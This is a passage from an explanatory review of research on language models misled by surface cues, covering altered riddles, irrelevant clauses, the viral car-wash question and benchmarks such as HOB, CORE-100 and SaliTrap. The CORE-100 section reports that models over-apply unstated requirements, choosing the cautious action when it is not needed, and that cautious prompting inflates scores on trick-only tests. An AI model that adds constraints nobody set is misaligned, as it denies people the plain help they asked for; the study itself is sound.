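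These results show that a model's success can depend on details that should not matter. They do not show template recall, because the same method works for every pair of numbers, and a model that had stored it would have solved them all. A model might instead have stored the answers for particular numbers, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some versions of the problem leaked into the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results differed between versions that appeared before its release and those that appeared after.

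Changing the numbers in a problem can affect newer models much less. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere, which the models solved by writing short programs. For 346 of the problems, the researchers also made five versions with new numbers. None of the 16 model configurations did significantly worse on the new versions, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about two points.

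### Information that the answer does not need

In a second experiment, which holds up better than the number swap, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

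The table compares this edit with one that makes the problems harder. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10. A 60-minute call costs $31 under the original rules and $18 under the harder version's rules.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | One irrelevant clause |
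| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

All six models lost more accuracy from one irrelevant clause than from two conditions that they had to use. The irrelevant clause adds no step to the solution, so ordinary difficulty is a poor explanation for the drops, which are also far too large to be chance. Each prompt normally contained eight solved problems. When the researchers replaced these with eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, most of the drop remained, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

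In the kiwi problem, the models went wrong by departing from the old solution, which was still correct and would have given 190, so this was not a template recall error. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the training data contained many similar sentences that did call for subtraction, so the wording itself prompts a model to subtract. They observed that models also tend to multiply whenever a problem mentions a discount. On this account, the clause is a surface cue that triggers a single memorised step of arithmetic.

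Some of the added clauses are odd enough to mislead a careful reader. In one problem, the question is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both removed the donated items first and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned for a reason. o1-preview made a less excusable error on a problem in which Liam's shopping comes to $291 at today's prices. The question was what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview answered with last year's total, $261.90.

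The models in that experiment date from 2024, but irrelevant text also misled later ones. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added to each a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.7 Max, answered each problem five times with the passage and five times without it, then repeated the test with a request to explain the answer. The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points.

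Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With the passage added, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer on every attempt, while the answers of reasoning models varied more. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of replies with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The final answer still followed from the stated reasoning almost as often as before, so the replies gave little sign that anything was wrong.

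The economics problems were new and unpublished, so the models had no original solutions to recall. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't enter training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether every added passage is irrelevant. Checking matters more here than in the kiwi problem, because an extra sentence about a market can subtly change an economic model.

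### Edits that break the usual method

Template recall is easier to see when the old method no longer works. Huang and colleagues built their 279 pairs of altered problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits and kept them as small as possible. The simple edits mostly change a number. The hard edits change something the original solution relied on, such as a symmetry, or make a number so large that counting every case is impractical.

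| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The strongest models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, lost almost no accuracy on the simple edits. MetaMath-13B, a small, older model, depended on the exact problems. It solved 32% of the originals from the part of MATH intended for training, but only 5% of those from the part reserved for testing. On the simple edits, it solved 7% and 8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared once the details changed.

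The hard edits lowered every model's score. To separate errors caused by recall from those caused by the added difficulty, Huang and colleagues selected the problems where a model failed the hard edit but had solved the original or the simple edit. These made up between 20% and 47% of all problems, depending on the model. They then compared each wrong solution with the correct solutions to the easier versions. They classed arithmetic slips, missed cases and gaps in knowledge as general errors, and attributed an error to memorisation if the model assumed a condition that the edit had removed or applied the original technique without checking whether it still worked.

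They used this method to estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The estimates come from reading only 20 errors, so the gap between the two models means little, but they do show that blind reuse of a method was common and did not cause most failures. The two causes can also occur together, since a model that cannot find the new method may fall back on the memorised one. A worked example can encourage this reuse. When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, some models missed the difference and copied the method.

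Ran and colleagues found a way to detect when a model reuses a standard method, without interpreting each solution. They changed one condition in each of 67 atmospheric-science problems so that the standard method would give a particular wrong answer, which they calculated in advance. If a model's answer was within 2% of that wrong answer, it had very probably used the standard method.

In one problem, two balls slide towards each other on a frictionless surface at a latitude of 43° north. The Earth's rotation bends their paths to the right, so at a low enough speed they miss each other. The balls are 4 cm wide, their centres start 8 cm apart, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The standard method assumes that the paths are almost straight, so each ball must drift 2 cm sideways while it travels 4 cm to the midpoint. A ball moving at speed V drifts f × (4 cm)² ÷ (2V),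 where f is the strength of the rotation effect, about 0.0000995 per second at this latitude. Setting this drift equal to 2 cm gives V = f × 4 cm, or about 0.0000040 metres per second.

At these distances, though, the paths are far from straight. Each ball moves round a circle of radius R = V/f, and the closest that the two centres come to each other, in centimetres, is

√(8² + (2R)²) − 2R

The balls just miss when this equals 4, which happens when R = 3. The right speed is therefore f × 3 cm, or about 0.0000030 metres per second. At the speed given by the standard method, the centres would come within 3.3 cm of each other, so the balls would collide. Nine model configurations tried the problem three times each, and 18 of the 27 attempts gave the predicted wrong speed. Seven of the nine configurations made the mistake at least once.

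This altered problem is clearly harder than one in which the straight-line method works, but some others in the set are no harder than their originals. One original asks how fast the temperature changes when an east wind blows and the air is warmer further east. An east wind comes from the east, so it brings warmer air. The altered version has an eastward wind, which blows towards the east and brings colder air. Only the sign of the answer changes, yet 8 of 27 attempts gave the sign that fits the original. People also confuse these two terms, so some of the errors may be misreadings.

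To allow for differences in ability, Ran and colleagues measured how often each model failed an altered problem after solving its original.

| Model | Originals right | Altered problems right | Failed after solving the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 97.0% | 96.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 90.5% | 87.1% | 6% |
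| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.1% | 82.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.6% | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1% | 73.1% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, reasoning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7% | 57.2% | 36% |

The last column includes all failures, not only those that matched the stored answer. It shows that stronger models rarely failed an altered problem when they had solved the original, and that reasoning reduced the failure rate in all four models tested with and without it. Weaker models sometimes mentioned the decisive fact and then dismissed it. For example, one problem takes place at 80° north and requires a correction for the Earth's curvature. DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote a program that took the latitude and the Earth's radius as inputs, but it described them as "not needed" and calculated the answer for a flat surface.

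The low rates at the top of the table probably make the best models look better than they are. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 altered problems, and the researchers discarded any problem that no leading model could solve.

### Old answers to reversed questions

A problem's question can also be reversed while its story stays the same. *ReverseMath* does this automatically by hiding one number in a problem, stating the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. In a reversed version of the kiwi problem, the model would be told that Oliver has 190 kiwis in total and asked how many he picked on Saturday. The correct answer would be 58, and a model that replied 190 would have repeated the answer to the original problem.

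The study tested 20 downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and they rarely gave the original answer to a reversed problem. They did so for 2.9% of reversed problems from MATH-500, a selection from the 2021 MATH benchmark, and 1.4% of those from GSM8K, also from 2021. The rate was 0.4% for the AIME 2025 competition and 0.2% for AgentCoMa, a 2026 benchmark. Older problems are more likely to have appeared in training data, so the pattern is consistent with memorisation. However, the rate was higher for problems derived from GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, than for those from GSM8K. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the kinds of answer they require.

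The highest rate, 5.7%, came from a cruder way of reversing GSM8K problems, which left the original question in the text and added the new one after it. A model that returned the old answer may have answered the original question instead of the new one.

Every reversed problem states the old answer, so a model can copy it from the prompt without having memorised it. This weakens the earlier example of a model that correctly calculated −1 but then gave the original answer, 20, because it could have taken 20 from the question. The model's reply also said that a number of feet cannot be negative, which suggests that the implausible result led it to give another number. Such cases were rare. Among the GSM8K problems, about 17% of the replies that returned the old answer contained inconsistent arithmetic, or roughly one in 400 of all replies.

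Reversing a problem did not consistently make it harder. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 16% on the original AIME 2025 problems and 44% on the reversed ones, while Nvidia's Nemotron 32B fell from 71% to 44% on AgentCoMa. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems more often than models from different families. Shared training data or shared training methods could explain this. *ReverseMath* describes its evidence of memorisation as suggestive, and confirming it would require access to the models' training data.

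### Altered cases in medicine

The clearest medical examples resemble the altered riddles. In an old puzzle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "He is my son." People who assume that surgeons are men fail to see that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, changed the story so that the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

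The same error appeared in a standard dilemma of medical ethics, in which parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered case the parents have already agreed to the transfusion, so there is no dilemma. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. Both edits make the problem easier, so the most likely explanation is that the models recalled the familiar version. The study illustrates the error with a few scenarios, so it cannot show how common the error is in medical questions generally.

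*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mARC-QA, a benchmark of clinical scenarios designed to provoke the *Einstellung* effect that Luchins demonstrated with water jars. A familiar pattern in the case suggests a standard response that does not fit the details. Models including o1 and Gemini did worse than physicians and were overconfident in their answers. The physicians' better scores suggest that the questions were not just too hard or too obscure. But the main comparison is between models and physicians, not between a familiar case and its altered version, so a model's wrong answer could reflect either a recalled pattern or a gap in its medical knowledge.

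## Can a surface cue mislead a model when no famous puzzle is involved?

A surface cue can mislead a model even when the question is not based on a well-known puzzle. For example, in the car-wash question that spread online in February 2026, a user wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

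### Walk or drive?

The question comes from a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kévin, who tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral. All four recommended walking. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the question drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

The altered riddles could mislead a model because it had stored the answer to the original. The car-wash question had no famous original with the answer "walk", so the error is not template recall. It also needs no specialist knowledge and only one step of reasoning. But the question mentions a short distance, which is a good reason to walk on most errands. A model that has learned to link short distances with walking will get this errand wrong unless it takes into account that the car has to be at the car wash.

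In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, then ten more times. On the single run, 42 of the 53 models wrongly said to walk. Only five models were right in all ten later runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 were never right in those runs. The usual reason given for walking was that such a short walk saves time and fuel.

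Some right answers came with irrelevant reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, claiming that producing the food to fuel a walk would pollute more than the car would. In the next ten runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

The polling company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. But more than a quarter of the people chose walking, so a hurried reader can get the question wrong too.

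The models that failed seem to have had the necessary knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. That follow-up gives away most of the answer, but the model still had to know that a car wash needs a car. In about a tenth of the wrong answers in Jo's experiments, a model said that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

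### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues measured the effect of distance in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Running a model locally lets researchers read the exact probability of each possible next word. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers, without letting the model write anything first:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

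A positive score means the model favours walking over driving, and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 2.3, "walk" is ten times as probable as "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six.

Li and colleagues then repeated the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. For that trip, walking makes sense if the shop is nearby and driving if it is further away.

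If the need for the car settles the matter for a model, the distance to the car wash should not affect its choice. Its score would stay below zero throughout, and a graph of score against distance would be flat. If the model instead decides mainly by distance and treats the car as one more consideration, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

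Here δ is a roughly constant negative shift towards driving. All seven models fitted this second description, with correlations between the two curves ranging from 0.80 to 0.97.

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
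| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |

GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it hardly favoured walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. Its shift towards driving was smaller than that of four models that failed. If it had started from GPT-OSS-20B's coffee-shop score of +4.6, the same shift would have left it at about +2.1, and it would have recommended walking. Qwen3-4B shifted four times as far, but it had favoured walking so strongly that it still gave the wrong answer.

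The slope of GPT-OSS-120B's curve is weaker evidence, because a model that accounted for the need for the car could still become more confident about driving as the distance grew. But the model's success did not carry over when Wunderlich asked it to give a reason along with its choice. It then recommended driving in only one of ten runs.

The comparison with a coffee shop also has a weakness, because the word "car" appears in only one of the two questions and might by itself make "drive" more probable. The shift may therefore overstate how much weight the models gave to the need for a car.

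Li and colleagues found the same kind of curve for a trip to fill the tank at a petrol station and a trip to replace a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The tyre question is a poor test, however, because its answer key gives driving as the correct choice, while the same paper lists driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that cannot work.

### Other requirements that a question leaves unsaid

Li and colleagues wrote the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widely such errors occur. Each scenario has a cue, such as a short distance or a low price, that favours an easy option, and an unstated requirement that rules that option out. For example, a shop may be closed or a sofa too heavy to carry. The 14 models tested were right on 84.2% of the questions where the requirement applied.

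Models did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Their average accuracy on these was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement. Meta's Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of the car-wash type right.

HOB also includes 19 scenarios with three versions each, which vary the strength of the cue but keep the requirement the same. For example, the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door" in one version, a ten-minute walk away in another and about two miles away in the third. Average accuracy on these scenarios rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the cue weakened, which is evidence that the cue itself matters.

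HOB cannot reliably measure selectivity, the change in a model's choice when the requirement is removed, because most of its versions without the requirement differ too much from the originals in other ways. The paired versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal edit.

### One word changed

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in closely matched pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, the only difference is whether the object is a couch or a lamp. The easy option works for the lamp but fails for the couch, which is too heavy to carry.

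Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios and finalised each batch of accepted ones before showing it to any model. The car-wash question's identifier in HOB appears on the list of rejected scenarios, so the raters may not have agreed on that question.

In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The researchers calculated selectivity as they had for the car-wash and gift-card questions, but replaced driving with the constrained action (the one that meets the requirement).

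Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the constrained action when it was needed, but also chose it 18% of the time when it was not. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a selectivity of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and the human raters' was 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867.

| Model | Constrained action when needed | Constrained action when not needed | Selectivity | Right when an object had to be at the destination |
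| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 48% |
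| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 28% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and by too little to rule out chance. The human score is probably too high a standard, because the researchers kept the scenarios on which those same raters agreed.

The third column shows how often each model over-applied the requirement, acting as if it held when it did not. A test that contains only the trick versions cannot detect this error. GPT-5.4 would score 92% on such a test. On the versions without the requirement it was right 69% of the time, so its average over both is about 80.5%. The size of the overstatement follows from the two error rates:

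overstatement = ½ × (rate of over-applying − rate of missing)

For GPT-5.4 this is ½ × (0.31 − 0.08), or about 11 percentage points. A test of only trick questions therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that over-applies requirements more often than it misses them, as all ten models did. It also changes the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on the trick versions alone but fourth on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, and it did not usually miss an applicable requirement in any scenario. A prompt that makes a model more cautious can raise its score on trick questions in the same way.

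An automatic grader can over-apply a requirement too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers. When its instructions described the requirement from the trick version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the other version as wrong. It made no mistakes when the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the reply.

Some models were still making the car-wash error in July 2026, as the last column of the table shows. These results cover only 16 scenarios, but the differences between models are large. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right when an object had to be at the destination, while GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time. In a scenario about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly recommended driving in only 46% of their answers.

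### Impossible tasks full of numbers

Numbers can also lead a model to do a pointless calculation. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (July 2026) call this "salience bias", in which a prominent but irrelevant detail outweighs a basic requirement of the task. They tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that cannot be done as described.

In one task, translated from Chinese, a shopper has 280 yuan of goods and wants to pay with 28 amusement-park tokens worth 10 yuan each. The supermarket takes 30 yuan off purchases over 200 yuan, and the shopper asks how much to pay and how much change to expect. The arithmetic gives a price of 250 yuan and 30 yuan in change, but a supermarket does not accept amusement-park tokens. Other tasks involve carrying sand in an open funnel, navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field, and studying tomorrow to improve yesterday's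 exam result.

An AI grader sorted the replies by whether the model noticed the problem and what it did next. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Noticed and refused | Noticed but did the task anyway | Never objected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
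| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of the 12 models and MiniMax-M2.7 the lowest. Wu and colleagues use a strict standard, counting only the first column as success. A reply that warns the shopper about the tokens and then works out the sum is less useful than a refusal, but much better than one that gives no warning. GLM-5.1 scored half as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on the strict measure, but it failed to object in slightly fewer cases.

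When GLM-5.1 noticed the problem at the start of its reply, it still did the task about 62% of the time. The paper reports 86.2%, but its formula leaves out the replies in which the model noticed the problem and refused. The 86.2% figure also conflicts with the rates in the table, because together they would account for about 107% of the replies.

These rates do not reflect everyday use, because the researchers rewrote tasks until they misled a strong model, then kept the ones that did. They used four of the 12 models they later scored, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in this selection. Every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as it would on a test made up only of trick questions.

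In Wu and colleagues' tests, models did worse on tasks that contained more numbers, even within each of the four kinds of impossible task. But these were different tasks, and the ones with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons. HOB provides better evidence on this point because it varies the cue across three strengths within the same scenario.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge. They took replies in which four models had noticed the problem but done the task anyway, and asked the same models about the fact itself, without the story or the numbers. The models correctly rejected the impossible claim in 90% to 97% of cases. This was to be expected, because they had already noticed the problem the first time. The test doesn't show whether a model that never objected had the knowledge and failed to use it.

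### After the question spread

Later results on the car-wash question are harder to interpret, because newer models may have learned the answer from discussion of it. In March 2026, IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* quoted company researcher Marina Danilevsky as saying that the question no longer worked because it was on Reddit and had "been learned."

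Many models still got it wrong months later. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll available by early June 2026, put the original 50-metre question to 50 models. Of the 49 that voted, 36 chose walking, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 chose driving because the car had to be there. Three of the 13 models that chose driving gave other reasons, such as a 50-metre walk being too tiring.

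The poll recorded one vote per model, and single votes can be unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to walk, although it had recommended driving in all ten of Wunderlich's runs in February. Still, the result shows that most available models had not learned the answer from the internet discussion. Some could not have learned it in their original training because they predate the question.

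Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, followed the models over time, using a slightly different wording and a distance of 100 feet. According to the project's methods page, *The Carwash Test*, he asked once in a new chat and then deleted the chat to limit the chance that earlier tests would influence later ones. Models gave the right answer in 25 of the 38 runs before May 2026 and in 30 of the 51 runs on 3 May. The May runs included models he had not tested before, so the two totals do not measure a trend.

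One model, DeepSeek R1, did change its answer. In April, it worked out that the car had to be at the car wash, then concluded that the question was a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, it still treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. DeepSeek had updated the model in between, and Horrocks says he cannot tell whether the car-wash question had anything to do with the update.

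Asking the famous car-wash question again cannot show whether a model is reasoning better or has memorised the answer. If it has memorised "drive", the question is now like the original chameleon puzzle, and the gift-card version is like an altered one. A model that relies on the stored answer will wrongly say "drive" when someone only wants to buy a gift card 50 metres away.

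## Why does training teach a model to rely on surface cues?

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next word, and any feature that improves the prediction will do, whether or not it is what makes the answer right. At each position in a training text, the model incurs a penalty, which researchers call the loss:

loss = −log p(the word that actually comes next)

On web pages about the original chameleon puzzle, a model can lower its next-word loss with either a stored "no" or the remainder rule. Both produce the same prediction, so the loss does not favour the rule. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues formally that next-word loss pushes a model's weights in the same direction whether the model is learning a mere association or the causal relation behind it.

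Recognising a puzzle's surface cues and working out its answer give the same result unless the cues point to the wrong answer. Texts where they do are scarce, because people post the famous puzzle far more often than an altered one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes the events in a problem from the structure that determines its answer. The way people collect training data links certain events to certain structures, so a model learns to predict the answer partly from the events.

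### Word overlap in 2019

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen measured this kind of imbalance in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge."

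The models had learned the task from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In its training set, the shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261, so it is right for 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a separate shortcut about negation, so the exceptions were weaker evidence against the first shortcut than they seem.

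McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set in which the shortcut and two narrower versions of it fail on half of the pairs. All four models they tested had scored well on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, the models were almost always right where the shortcuts worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the shortcuts failed. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

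BERT did well on other grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object, so it probably had the information it needed. Adding sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors. Both findings suggest that the models relied on word overlap mainly because their training data had too few examples where it led to the wrong answer.

### Why the easier feature comes first

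A model that used word order correctly would have got all 2,419 of those MNLI pairs right, whereas the shortcut gets 261 wrong. Training may still produce the shortcut partly because models learn it faster. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network that receives a list of inputs, each either +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone. The third input usually matches the answer but doesn't determine it.

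The network provably learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It then gets most examples right by a wide margin, so there is little loss left to reduce, and it barely learns to compare the first two inputs. As the list of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the answer and 0% on those where it does not. This happens even though the labels contain no errors and the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the comparison without the shortcut.

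The proof assumes that counterexamples become vanishingly rare as the list of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that when counterexamples made up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learned the comparison too and retained the shortcut. A two-layer network is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows how one network can contain both a rule and a shortcut that sometimes contradicts it.

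### Likely and unlikely answers

The habit of predicting text can also affect tasks that seem to have nothing to do with prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a language model's accuracy should depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the right output is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.) They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the versions of June 2023, on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

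| What varied | Task | Accuracy when common or likely | Accuracy when rare or unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Translating into a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding a message in the same cipher | 21% | 11% |

The cipher, rot-13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Each coded message has one correct solution. The steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words, so a person who knew the method would have little reason to do worse on the jumble. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer example, in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29,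 a number that people write less often.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely outputs with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output once the input is known:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well a candidate output fits the input. P(output), the *prior*, is how probable the output is before considering the input. Only one message fits a coded text, so the fit should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network estimates the fit imperfectly, so several messages keep some probability, and the prior then tips the result towards the most ordinary one. When GPT-4 decoded a text in a rarer cipher that shifts letters by 12 places, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

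They claim that a system trained on this prediction problem will tend to behave as if it calculated these two quantities, whether or not it actually does. They also claim that rare tasks are harder for models than common tasks of equal complexity, but not that models cannot do the rare ones.

Training tends to favour a riddle's original answer even when the riddle has been altered. In the training data, the riddle's wording usually precedes that answer, and every copy of the original, including semantic duplicates, can strengthen the association. The right answer to the altered version rarely follows such wording.

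Reasoning models reduce the effect but don't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group but only 47% in the least probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and seemed to do as well on them as on common ones until the tasks were made harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It also formed acronyms from second letters almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than for first letters.

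### A worked illustration

Bayes' rule also shows how an old answer can survive a changed word. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 95% of questions that look like riddles need a trick, so the odds in favour of a trick are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The cowboy in the question now leaves on Monday instead of Sunday. Suppose that this word is 10 times as likely to appear in a question with a literal answer as in one that needs a trick. The odds of a trick fall by a factor of 10:

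odds = 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9

P(trick) = 1.9 ÷ (1 + 1.9) ≈ 66%

The trick reading is still more probable. But if the word favours the literal reading by 100 to 1, the odds of a trick fall to 0.19, a probability of about 16%. The two readings are equally probable when the word favours the literal one by 19 to 1.

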